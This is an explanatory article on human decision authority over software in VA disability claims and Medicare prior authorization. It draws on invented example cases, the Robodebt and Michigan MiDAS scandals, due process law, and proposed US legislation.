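# Human decision authority over AI in public benefits and medical care

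## What is the difference between AI informing a decision and making it?

Human decision authority over AI is the principle that a person must make certain official decisions about another person, even when software has helped to prepare them. It matters most where an agency or insurer handles very many cases, each of great importance to someone. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays monthly compensation to former service members for injuries and illnesses that arose or worsened in service. It processed over 3 million disability and pension claims in fiscal year 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *VA is increasingly looking to AI to enhance claims processing* (2026). Medicare, the federal health insurance for people aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people, now uses private technology companies to screen requests for certain treatments in six states. Officials in both programmes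 promise that software alone will not refuse anyone.

A determination is the official act that grants, denies, reduces or ends a benefit or coverage for one person. An adverse determination goes against the applicant or patient. Decision support is software that gathers, summarises, scores or recommends while a person issues the determination. Formally, then, AI informs a decision when a person issues the determination and makes the decision when no person does. But the determination comes near the end of a long series of steps, and software can now do most of the earlier ones.

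### Two cases, step by step

The examples in this section are two invented people. Dana Cole, a Navy veteran, receives VA compensation for high blood pressure and is asking for a higher rating, the percentage (0 to 100, in steps of ten) that determines her monthly payment. Robert Hale, 71, lives in Ohio and has osteoarthritis of the knee. His surgeon proposes an arthroscopy, an operation inside the joint through small incisions. Medicare will pay only if the operation is medically necessary, meaning clinically justified for him under Medicare's coverage rules. The surgeon can request a decision before operating, which is called prior authorization. Under WISeR, the Medicare pilot that covers Ohio, that request goes to one of the technology companies. If the surgeon skips prior authorization, the bill is reviewed before Medicare pays it.

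The first step is intake. VA acknowledges Cole's claim on screen if she files online, or by letter if she mails it. Hale's surgeon has more to submit. *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, lists procedure and diagnosis codes, recent visit notes, relevant imaging, earlier treatments and a rationale for medical necessity. Software can log all these submissions and check them for gaps. The Veterans Benefits Administration (2022), the branch of VA that handles claims, lists automated intake and even an "automated eligibility determination" among its tools. Intake already involves a little interpretation. If Cole writes "heart trouble", somebody or something must match her words to a condition that has rating criteria, and a wrong match would lead VA to look for evidence of the wrong illness.

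Most of the time spent on a disability claim goes to gathering evidence. As of a July 2026 hearing, 80% of VA's 600,000 pending claims were at this stage, according to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns from Congress*. Traditionally, one VA employee collects the records and a second, the rating representative (here "the rater"), decides the claim. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed for VBA’s Claims Automation Project* (2023) describes software that took over the first employee's initial search in blood-pressure claims, pulling readings and medications from treatment records.

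The software then checks whether the file holds enough medical evidence. If it does, the claim is marked "Ready for Decision" and goes to a rater, according to the Veterans Benefits Administration's *Automated Decision Support (ADS) VSO Quick Reference Guide* (2022). If it does not, the software orders a medical examination or drafts an order for an employee to check. VA says such an order can go out within a day of the claim being opened. People still have to search the sources that the software cannot reach. In Hale's case, the surgeon's office gathers the evidence, so the company sees only what the office chose to send.

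The summary comes next. VA's tool condenses Cole's file into a document that groups findings by condition, puts what its designers consider the most useful information first, and links to the original records. The rater must still open the full file and check. A program could similarly condense Hale's notes, placing each of Medicare's coverage criteria next to the relevant passage.

Some AI tools go slightly further and score or recommend. Margarita Devlin, a senior VA benefits official, told Congress that employees see screens that mark each element of a claim as "satisfied", but that the tool "does not make any decisions", according to Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026). FedScoop describes a VA rating system that goes further by producing a rules-based result, which an employee can override. Under VA's AI strategy of October 2025, AI would automate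 "preliminary adjudication", according to Nextgov/FCW. That presumably means a draft result for a person to confirm, though the phrase could cover more.

In Cole's case, the rater makes the determination by weighing the evidence and setting the percentage. In Hale's, the company issues either an affirmation or a non-affirmation, WISeR's term for refusing a prior authorization request, usually within three days. Unlike in Cole's case, software may approve Hale's request without anyone looking at it, because CMS wants "auto-approvals" wherever possible, but a clinician with relevant expertise must review every non-affirmation. A non-affirmation is notice to the surgeon that Medicare does not expect to pay for the operation. It does not forbid the operation, but it effectively prevents it for many patients.

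Somebody then has to tell the applicant the decision. Federal law requires VA's notice to identify the issues decided, summarise the evidence and the law, list any findings in the claimant's favour, name the elements missing from a denied claim, and explain how to see the evidence. Software can fill in most of such a letter from a template, but it has more trouble explaining the reasons for a decision. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that VA's automated letters to survivors could not adapt to cases that needed a fuller explanation. Hale learns of a refusal from his surgeon, who must warn him in writing before operating.

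An appeal is a request that someone reconsider the result. Cole has a year to file one. According to the law firm Hill & Ponton, her options include a supplemental claim with new evidence and a review by a more senior employee. Hale's surgeon can resubmit the request as often as he likes and can ask to discuss it with a physician at the company. But only a denied claim for payment can be formally appealed, and there is no such claim until the operation has taken place, so if Hale gives up on the operation, Hale has nothing to appeal. Software can sort and route these requests, but an appeal is valuable largely because someone with the power to change the result takes a fresh look at the file.

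### Where the decision lies

For its 2023 review, the VA Office of Inspector General examined a claim that involved three blood pressure readings taken on the same day. VA raters must go by the "predominant" reading, meaning the most common or prevailing one. The summary sheet listed only two of the readings, one of them high enough for an increase, and the rater granted the increase. The third reading, which was too low, was in the treatment records, but the rater appeared to have used only the sheet. Because only one of the three readings qualified, the evidence did not support the higher rating.

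A person formally made that determination, but its content depended on which numbers a search program had copied onto a page. The mistake happened to favour the veteran; had the program dropped a high reading instead of a low one, the same process could have produced a wrongful denial. The inspector general's team found duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence in the summaries for 28 of the 60 claims it sampled. Those claims, from 2021 and 2022, used an early version of the tool, which VA has since changed. One sheet dated a reading to 1902, decades before the veteran's birth. A rater can catch an error like that at a glance, but can't tell from the sheet alone that a reading is missing.

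VA's answer, given by another official, Sandra Flint, at the same congressional hearing as Devlin, is that a decision-maker who finds data missing can go and get it. The early summary sheets also carried a warning that they did not cover every source. This is a real safeguard, but a rater who repeats the whole search loses most of the time the software was meant to save. Relying on the summary instead in effect lets the software decide which facts count. Raters told the inspector general's team that even with the warning, there was a risk of deciding from the sheet alone.

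This problem existed before software. In the traditional process, one employee chose the records and another decided on them, and a careless colleague could miss a reading. But an employee's lapse affects only the files that employee handles, while a defect in a program recurs in every claim with the same features until somebody fixes it.

European data protection law gives people special safeguards against fully automated decisions, and legal scholars have worked on the same difficulty there. Binns and Veale (2021), in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, argue that such laws leave unclear which stage of a process counts as "the decision", and that automation at an early stage can rule out outcomes before any person takes part. This could happen in Cole's claim well before the summary. If software finds her file sufficient, she may get no new examination, and the rater will never see what an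 examiner would have found. Binns and Veale also point out that a process with adequate human input overall can leave some people with none. WISeR is designed to allow this, since a request that software approves need never reach a reviewer. That is much easier to defend than letting refusals skip review, because the person left out got what he asked for.

### Fixed rules, predictive models and language models

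These examples involve several kinds of software, which fail in different ways. Fixed-rule automation follows instructions that people wrote in advance, such as "if the death certificate lists this condition and the applicant is the surviving spouse, grant the claim". The same facts always produce the same result, and an auditor can in principle read the rule that produced it.

Developers fit a predictive model to past cases instead of giving it such a list, and the model produces a score or category for each new case, such as the likelihood that a patient will come to harm. VA clinicians already use algorithms to identify veterans at high risk of self-harm. These scores can be accurate across thousands of people and still be wrong about the person under review.

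Language models, the technology behind chatbots, generate text, such as a summary of a medical file or a draft of the reasons for a decision. They typically fail by writing a fluent summary that leaves something out or makes something up. In a January 2026 advisory, VA's inspector general warned that chat tools in VA clinics could produce inaccurate output, including omissions, according to Military Times' *VA uses hundreds of AI systems* (2026). The GAO, Congress's audit agency, adds that generative AI can hinder accountability, partly because even its designers may not fully understand how it works.

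At VA, the clearest case of software making decisions on its own is relatively simple automation that follows fixed rules. Since May 2020 the agency has used it on claims from the survivors of veterans who died of service-connected conditions. The system scans the application and the death certificate, extracts data and applies the rules. If every rule is met, it can grant the benefit, authorise payment and write the letter without anyone taking part. Claims that the rules cannot grant go to staff. The VA Office of Inspector General estimated that this process produced about 8,100 grants in the year to August 2024. In July 2026 a VA official told Congress that a trained employee decides "every disability claim". That does not contradict the use of automation here, because survivors' claims are a separate benefit, but a listener could easily miss the distinction.

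A law limited to "AI" may therefore miss software that decides cases outright, depending on how it defines the term. VA's own descriptions of its disability claims tool, Automated Decision Support, are inconsistent. Its press secretary told Military Times that the tool is not interchangeable with "AI", because automation does only "exactly what it's programmed to do". Yet VA lists the tool in its inventory of AI uses, where the entry refers to machine learning. The blood-pressure sheets came from what the inspector general called a rules-based search engine, so a statute that covered only systems that learn from data might not have applied to the missing reading. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal scholar, warned in a 2022 Jotwell review of Binns and Veale's article that AI legislation confined to data-driven systems leaves out deterministic ones that may matter just as much to the people affected.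 Congress avoided the problem in one respect in 2022 by using a wider word when it told VA to plan for claims processing in which "automation" "should not be end-to-end".

### Three forms of rule

Lawmakers who want a person in the process can choose from three basic forms of rule. A reserved-decision rule allows only a person, often one with a stated qualification such as a medical licence, to make the decision. The rule can cover every outcome or, as in WISeR, only refusals.

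A sole-basis rule forbids an adverse determination based only on an automated output, but allows the output to be one factor among others. European law has a similar but broader rule. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, describes a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless the person expressly consents, a contract requires the processing, or legislation authorises it.

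Under a right to human review afterwards, software issues the determination, and the affected person can then ask a human to reconsider it. This form costs the agency the least because most people never ask, but it gives the least protection to people who do not know they have grounds to ask.

None of the three alone would have put the third blood-pressure reading in front of the rater. The rater made the decision, which would have satisfied a reserved-decision rule. A sole-basis rule for adverse determinations would not have applied to a grant, and if the error had instead led to an adverse determination, the agency could have pointed to the rater's signature to show that the AI was not the sole basis. A later reviewer would have found the reading only by checking the treatment records instead of the same sheet.

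## Why do some legislators want a person to decide?

Legislators who propose such rules mostly worry that software will refuse people without anyone looking at their cases. In May 2026, for example, Representative Paul Gosar, an Arizona Republican, offered an amendment to the bill that funds VA. Gosar's *Amendment to H.R. 8469, as Reported* (2026) would stop the agency from spending money to make a final determination on a disability claim "using artificial intelligence". In September, two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Doctors Not AI Act, which would allow only a licensed health professional to refuse insurance coverage for lack of medical necessity.

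Some of these legislators' reasons are about accuracy, and would no longer hold if software made fewer mistakes than people. Others are actually reasons to explain a refusal and let the person affected contest it. Only a few would still apply if software never made mistakes.

### What the sponsors say

Disability determinations often involve "nuanced medical evidence, individualized circumstances, and credibility assessments", Gosar's spokesman Anthony Foti said, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose to establish AI guardrails for VA in FY27 funding*. Any list of criteria leaves out some individual circumstances. Suppose Dana Cole's blood pressure is under control only because she takes a drug that makes her dizzy. A program that looks for blood pressure readings would miss the dizziness, but an attentive rater might see that it could support a further claim.

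Credibility is a narrower issue, because only some claims depend on it. A cuff measures blood pressure, so nobody has to decide whether Cole is telling the truth about hers. If she claimed for back pain that flares up a few days a month, the file might contain little beyond her own account, and someone would have to decide whether to believe it. VA raters usually do this from paper, without meeting the veteran, so they have less evidence than the phrase "credibility assessment" suggests. Both of Foti's points are about accuracy, so they would count against his rule if software proved better than raters at judging such accounts.

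VA says its employees already make every final decision. If so, Gosar's amendment would not forbid anything VA does now. Foti presented the amendment as a guardrail to put up before the agency relies on AI for such important decisions. VA does plan to use more AI. Its 2025 inventory listed 28 uses in claims processing, most of them not yet deployed.

André Carson, an Indiana Democrat, proposed a different kind of amendment to the same bill. His *Amendment to H.R. 8469, as Reported* (2026) would bar VA and the Defense Department from using AI that had not been reviewed for bias based on gender, sex or race, but it does not require a person to make any decision. That review, perhaps with a test of accuracy, could satisfy a legislator who cared only about correct and even-handed results.

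The sponsors of the Doctors Not AI Act mainly appeal to clinical judgment. Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, said that every patient's needs are unique and that AI "should never have the final say" in denying necessary care, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Landsman's *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions* (2026). Kim Schrier, a Washington Democrat and a physician, warned that insurers' automated systems can make dangerous decisions about treatment. A program could reasonably learn to refuse knee arthroscopy, for example, because it does little for most people with osteoarthritis. But Robert Hale's surgeon may think he is an exception because a loose fragment makes his knee lock, and a reviewer who has treated knees is likely to see why that matters.

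This argument is also mainly about accuracy, and it depends on who the reviewer is. Insurers have long used doctors to review requests, and treating physicians often think poorly of these reviewers. Common Dreams' *Advocates Call for End of Deadly Tactic Used by For-Profit Health Insurers* describes an American Medical Association survey in which only 16% of physicians who took part in "peer-to-peer" discussions with an insurer's doctor said the peer was often or always qualified. These are the opinions of one side in a dispute, but they explain why the bill requires "appropriate expertise" as well as a licence.

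Rep. Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, also wants patients to be confident that a qualified professional is "ultimately accountable" for these decisions, according to his office's *Protecting Patients From AI Insurance Denials* (2026). A patient's lawyer can question a doctor under oath, and a state board can take away the doctor's licence, but nobody can do either to a program. Carrie Rheingans, a state representative behind two similar bills in Michigan, made much the same point in FOX 47 News's *Michigan lawmakers push to regulate AI used in health insurance claims*, saying that AI has no medical degree and no licence. Unlike the arguments about accuracy, this one applies even if the software makes no mistakes.

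The remaining worry is that companies will profit from denying care. Greg Landsman, the Ohio Democrat who leads the bill, said the administration wants to use the WISeR pilot to save money and send much of the savings to technology companies, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *[Had WISeR] Gone Through Congress, it Would Not Have Passed*. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, objects that WISeR's vendors receive a share of the spending they prevent, according to Becker's ASC's *The ChatGPT, health tech vendor reckoning*. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, replies that the pilot roots out waste and that clinicians have the final say over denials. Private insurers also reject the charge. Cigna's chief executive told a House committee in early 2026 that AI is "never used for a denial" at the company.

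A human decision could restrain a profit-seeking insurer. A doctor may be unwilling to refuse care that a patient plainly needs. A doctor's time also costs money, so an insurer that must pay for ten minutes of it per refusal has less reason to refuse thousands of requests in the hope that few patients will appeal. But the doctor works for the insurer too. Hannah Garden-Monheit, who co-wrote the policy brief that Common Dreams reports on, recalls that UnitedHealthcare repeatedly refused her father rehabilitation after an amputation, at one point because he had learned to hop from his bed to a chair. The refusals she describes did not require AI. The Center for Health & Democracy, an advocacy group, wants to stop AI from making decisions that alter care, but acknowledges in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* that protecting patients also means confronting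 the incentives that make denial profitable. Barrett's separate bill, which would make insurers spend more of their premiums on care, would address the profit motive more directly.

These reasons appeal across party lines. In 2025 Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws limiting AI in health insurance decisions, according to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026). Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, also wants restrictions, although President Trump's December 2025 order seeks to override most state regulation of AI. A Fox News poll that month found that 63% of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI. Such a broad coalition can agree that "a person must decide" and still disagree about the person's role.

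### Due process

Lawyers have an older argument based on the US Constitution, which forbids government to take away a person's property without "due process of law", meaning a fair procedure. The Supreme Court treats some public benefits as property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that officials in New York must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments, since a family wrongly cut off might have nothing to live on while it appealed. Recipients had to be able to appear in person, question witnesses against them and get a decision with reasons from an impartial official. The Court thought written submissions were a poor substitute for appearing in person, especially where the official had to judge whether someone was telling the truth.

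*Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) gave benefit recipients less protection. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability benefits, and the Court held that the government could stop such benefits before holding a hearing. Judges still apply the Court's test in such cases. They weigh the person's interest in the benefit, the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

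Roughly, a safeguard is worth having when the loss from a wrongful refusal, multiplied by the reduction in its probability, is greater than the safeguard's cost per case, though courts do not calculate this. If a wrongful refusal costs an applicant $10,000 and a human check lowers the chance of one from 6% to 4%, the check is worth 0.02 × $10,000 = $200 a case, and a government that could buy it for $50 should do so. If the reviewer simply approves whatever the AI recommends, the check is worth nothing because it does not lower the chance of a wrongful refusal.

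*Mathews* also poses a problem for Foti's argument. One reason the Court gave for denying Eldridge an earlier hearing was that disability cases mostly depend on routine medical reports and that credibility is an issue in only some of them.

Courts have said little about whether due process requires a person to decide when software is available. The closest they have come is in a long dispute over an automated system in Michigan, where a federal appeals court in 2019 allowed unemployment claimants to sue over an alleged loss of benefits without notice or a hearing. In its 2023 opinion in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw), the same court recalled that the claimants were entitled to notice and a hearing whether a computer or a person had prompted the termination.

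Due process therefore supports an explanation and a timely hearing more strongly than it supports having a person make the first decision. It binds only governments, so it does not help a patient refused coverage by a private insurer. *Goldberg* and *Mathews* both concerned people already receiving a benefit, and the Supreme Court has not settled how far the same protection covers applicants.

### Robodebt

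The most expensive cautionary case is Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme that began as a pilot in 2015. Australia's income support payments depend on what a recipient earns each fortnight (two weeks), and recipients report those earnings as they go. Robodebt compared these reports with tax records, which show income for the whole year. If the two did not match and the recipient did not supply payslips or other proof, the scheme could spread the year's income evenly over the fortnights and treat the result as what the person had earned in each.

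Someone might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, lost the job, and spent the other 13 on benefit with no earnings. Their tax record would show A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights. The scheme would have used that average as their income for each fortnight on benefit, even though they had correctly reported earning nothing.

Suppose, for example, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) The person earned nothing and was entitled to the full A$500, but the scheme would assume earnings of A$1,000 and calculate an entitlement of A$50. It would then record an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights and issue a debt of A$5,850 to someone who owed nothing.

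Averaging income gives the right answer only for people who earn about the same amount all year, and many people on benefits do not. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who analysed Robodebt for the official inquiry, wrote in Austaxpolicy that averaging was especially unsuitable for students because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had noticed the problem in 2017 and assumed that officials "can't possibly have done that".

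The Robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme 'cruel and crude'*. It continued until November 2019, when the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone. The following year the government settled a class action and cancelled every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

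The Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted by Prime Minister Albanese in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable" in her preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). She found it remarkable how little interest there seemed to have been in the scheme's legality. Officials knew from the start that the scheme was inconsistent with social security law, according to Schneider's account of the findings in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

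Robodebt was not AI. People chose its formula, and a clerk applying that formula by hand would have produced the same false debts. One early version of the programme had "Manual Intervention" in its name, according to Services Australia, the agency that ran it. Automation allowed the programme to process many more cases. A clerk who had to phone employers about each mismatch would have worked through far fewer, and might have noticed how many of the debts were false.

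The scheme also shows the limits of relying on appeals. From 2017, members of Australia's administrative appeals tribunal ruled against averaging in individual cases, but the government kept using it for everyone else. A rule requiring a person to decide would have helped only if that person had been free to reject the formula. A binding legal opinion, or a test on a few hundred known pay histories, would have stopped the scheme sooner.

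### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan automated a harder question, whether someone had committed unemployment fraud. To find fraud, the state must show that the person was overpaid because of an intentional falsehood. Intent is a state of mind, so this is the sort of judgment Foti meant. From October 2013 to August 2015, software called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, could make the finding by itself.

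The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages that employers reported each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software spread the wages evenly over the quarter's 13 weeks, which is the Robodebt error on a smaller scale. Someone who worked for six weeks and then lost the job therefore appeared to have earned wages while collecting benefits.

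The software then sent a questionnaire about whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information and why the claimant had believed that the benefits were due, with a list of answers to choose from. MiDAS classified anyone who chose "I needed the money" as having committed intentional fraud, even if they had answered no to the question about false information. It did the same with anyone who did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post. Many people probably never saw the questions. MiDAS reviewed claims going back six years, so it posted questionnaires to online accounts that former claimants had no reason to check, and the agency kept writing to addresses that had returned its letters.

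A finding of fraud brought a penalty of up to four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest of 1% a month. If the claimant did not appeal within 30 days, the state could take tax refunds and wages. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman, who had drawn benefits after leaving a manufacturing company, that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been entitled to every payment and had not misled anyone, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022).

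Most accounts of MiDAS give an error rate of 93%. That figure comes from an early review in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The Associated Press (2017) specified that the computer alone had made the determination in these cases. The state then reviewed cases with some staff involvement. In May 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave an interim reversal rate of 47.5% for those cases. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gave the final figures for both groups that August.

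| Who made the original finding | Review | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | Early, December 2016 | 22,427 | 93% |
| Computer alone | Final, August 2017 | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, with some staff involvement | Interim, May 2017 | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Computer, then referred to an investigator | Final, August 2017 | 22,589 | 44% |

The final figures are better because they cover every unappealed finding in the period, but they still need care. A reversal meant that the state could not support its accusation of fraud, and in most reversed cases it maintained that the person had unintentionally received too much money. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, whatever the facts. The division between the groups is uncertain too. Computer-only cases make up 64% of the final count, but the agency estimated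 that only about 14.8% of its findings might have come from "auto-adjudication". The district court noted that the parties used that term inconsistently.

Human involvement may have lowered the error rate, but the table doesn't prove that it halved it, because the investigators saw different cases, perhaps harder or stronger ones. A 44% reversal rate is also terrible for an accusation of fraud. People who must apply a bad rule will still make bad decisions. Staff who made findings used the same decision trees as the software, and in the interim review, 72% of reversals in staff-assisted cases came from averaging wages over a quarter.

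A contractor recommended automation partly to change the habits of staff who hesitated to find fraud because they thought it too harsh on claimants. This favours human decision-makers, because the staff's reluctance was a safeguard that the state paid to remove. The state also had a financial interest in removing it. A state fund that receives penalties and interest from people accused of fraud grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

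The US Department of Labor found in 2015 that Michigan had broken federal law in several ways, including by deciding that claimants had lied without any staff member assessing their credibility and intent. This finding is probably the clearest official support for a human decision in either scandal, though it rests on an unemployment insurance statute, not the Constitution. By then the state agency had switched off automatic fraud findings and given the decision to trained staff, who were to contact the claimant or employer if they needed more information. The state agreed to repay more than $20.8 million after its reviews. In January 2024 a court approved a further $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people, some of whom had lost homes or gone bankrupt, as Carr (2024) recounts in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*.

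### Inconsistency, delay and better machines

Both scandals involved crude software, and critics of a human-decision rule can fairly ask how good the people are. The evidence on disability decisions is discouraging. Published Social Security Administration records show that, over the years, some judges who hear disability appeals have granted benefits in fewer than a fifth of their cases and others in more than nine-tenths. Regional differences explain some of this, but the gaps also appear between judges in the same office, who draw from much the same pool of cases. Jerry Mashaw and colleagues concluded as early as 1978, in *Social Security Hearings and Appeals*, that the result depended more on who decided a case than on its facts. A claimant who loses because of the judge's temperament suffers an injustice as real as one caused by a formula.

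Defenders of human decisions usually reply that a program, unlike a careless employee, repeats its mistake in every similar case, and that running it again won't correct the result. This is a good reason to worry about untested software, but a weaker defence of inconsistent people, because an isolated error does just as much harm to the person affected, and many people never appeal. Software could also help make people more consistent, for instance by showing a rater that colleagues have usually decided similar files the other way. A person would still decide, but the result would depend less on chance.

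The objection to having a person decide that legislators take most seriously is delay. Even a correct decision fails a veteran if it arrives after she has lost her home. In June 2024 the House voted 333 to 70 for an amendment supporting the use of AI to speed up VA claims (Bill Sponsor, *House Amendment 955 to House Bill 8580*, 2024). Debbie Wasserman Schultz, a Florida Democrat, told the House that using AI to help VA process claims "is a good thing" (Congressional Record, 2024).

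By 2021 Michigan had put people back in charge by requiring staff to review every accusation of unemployment fraud, but a claimants' lawyer still took calls every day about problems like the old ones, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021). The pandemic had meanwhile brought a flood of claims, many of them fraudulent. Bridge Michigan's *400K unemployment claims now flagged in Michigan fraud investigation* described people still waiting for money three months into the shutdown. In December 2022 the state had made no payments in nearly 80% of about 800,000 open fraud investigations, according to an audit that Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. Some of those claims were surely false, but the rest belonged to people who were still unpaid even though no one had wrongly accused them.

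Having a person make the final decision need not add much delay, at least at VA, where most pending claims are waiting for evidence rather than for a rater. A rule can still let software speed up evidence gathering. Delay also does the most harm when applicants must go without benefits while they wait. Michigan could have kept paying people while staff examined their claims, at the risk of paying some fraudsters. *Goldberg* required New York to do much the same for people already on welfare.

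Some legal scholars object that a well-tested system could be fairer than a person. In *Algorithm vs. Algorithm* (2022), Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai point out that critics tend to compare software with an ideal official. Real officials get tired, forget things and hold prejudices, and nobody can inspect their brains to learn why they refused a claim. The sensible comparison, they argue, is between two flawed processes, and software will do better at some tasks. Coglianese and David Lehr had already argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that agencies could use machine learning without violating due process. If *Mathews* is mostly about the risk of error, a more accurate program should pass its test more easily than a less accurate person.

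Aziz Huq goes further in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He considers several possible grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and getting reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and harm to others. He finds that none justifies a general right to a human decision, and instead proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". A system is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. For example, about 80% of the claims it rates as 80% likely to be valid are valid. Carson's amendment, which requires a test for bias, is much closer to Huq's position than to Gosar's.

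These scholars would not defend MiDAS, which nobody had tested in a way they would accept. But this also weakens their position as advice to legislators, who must write rules for the software that agencies actually buy, often in a hurry and to save money. Until someone has tested a system properly, requiring a person to decide may be a reasonable precaution, provided that the person can catch the system's errors. Experiments on reviewers call that ability into question.

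Testing is also harder in some cases than in others. VA's criteria for high blood pressure are mostly numbers, so an auditor can check a program's result against the readings. A program's judgment of how badly back pain limits someone's work can only be checked against what earlier raters decided, and those raters disagreed with each other. A system could match their average perfectly and still reproduce any mistakes they had in common. So the argument for machine decisions is weakest in the cases Foti described, though human decisions in those cases are not very reliable either.

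### Accountability and dignity

Suppose VA had a system that made fewer mistakes than its raters for every group of veterans, explained its results, and offered a prompt hearing before a person to anyone whose claim it denied. Foti's points and the argument from clinical judgment would then favour the system, and there would be few due process objections to it. Some people would still hesitate because of concerns about accountability and dignity.

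The argument from accountability holds only in part. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which describes its inquiry in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Their individual conduct could be investigated even though software had raised many of the debts. In Michigan the state paid, but two agency supervisors whom claimants had sued won immunity, because no earlier case had made it clear that the disputed forms and appeal procedures were unlawful. In both places the people worth questioning were those who designed or ran the system. Requiring a signature on each case might even have protected them, by making a junior employee answer for a formula she could not change. The argument supports having a responsible person, but it supports having one in every case only where the fault is likely to lie in the judgment of that case,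 as it might when a doctor turns down Hale's operation.

The argument from dignity applies directly to the individual decision. It holds that someone who asks the state for help is entitled to the attention of another person, who can understand what a refusal will mean, even if that does not improve the result. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) argue one version in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, which is that in a democracy, those who judge should themselves be open to the same kind of judgment. A rater may one day file a claim of her own, and some raters are veterans who already have, but a program can never be a claimant.

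Huq's doubts are strongest on the question of dignity. Much of what people want from a hearing, such as a chance to give their side and a reason for the result, does not require a person to make the decision. Most applicants also get little human attention now. Cole's rater, for example, will read her file but never meet her. Poor treatment today may be a reason to improve it rather than give up, but improving it would take more staff and longer waits, and some veterans would rather have the right rating this week than a stranger's consideration next spring. Since they are the ones entitled to that consideration, it seems odd to impose it on them. Dignity is therefore a better reason to let people insist on a human decision than to require one every time. The argument is strongest when a claim is refused, but it has no force if the person who signs the refusal has not read the file.

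## How do American laws and bills word the rule?

The United States has no general rule that a person must decide a claim for benefits or medical care. The rules in force are mostly state laws on health insurance, and nearly all cover only refusals. Gosar's amendment and the Doctors Not AI Act remain proposals. New York adopted a broad requirement for human review in public benefits in December 2024 but repealed it within eight weeks, before it took effect.

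These laws and bills are worded similarly, but small differences change what an agency or insurer may do. They differ in which acts they prohibit, whether they cover approvals, who must make the decision, how much AI may contribute, and what happens after a violation.

### Gosar's amendment

Gosar's one-sentence ban on a "final determination" made "using artificial intelligence" covers the "approval or denial" of a claim, so it is broader than almost every other text discussed here. It is narrow in other respects, because it would not apply to VA's automated grants to survivors, which are a different benefit, and it would lapse with the year's funding unless Congress renewed it.

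The amendment defines none of its main terms, and "using" is the hardest to interpret. It could mean only that VA may not let AI issue the decision, or it could also mean that a rater may not use AI to reach one. Under the broader reading, a rater who relied on an AI summary to set Dana Cole's percentage would have broken the rule. Gosar's spokesman told Nextgov that the aim was to keep AI as a "support tool", which favours the narrow reading, but the amendment contains no exception for support. VA would presumably choose the narrow reading too, since it makes current practice lawful.

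The term "artificial intelligence" is also open to argument, because VA's press secretary distinguishes the agency's main claims tool from AI. The word "final" is open to argument too, because VA's regulations treat a claim as finally adjudicated only when the time for seeking review has run out. Cole has a year to seek review, so VA could argue that a program's first decision on her claim was not yet final. That reading would be strained, but a drafter could rule it out by writing "any decision on a claim". The drafter could also define automated systems to include fixed rules and list the kinds of support that remain lawful.

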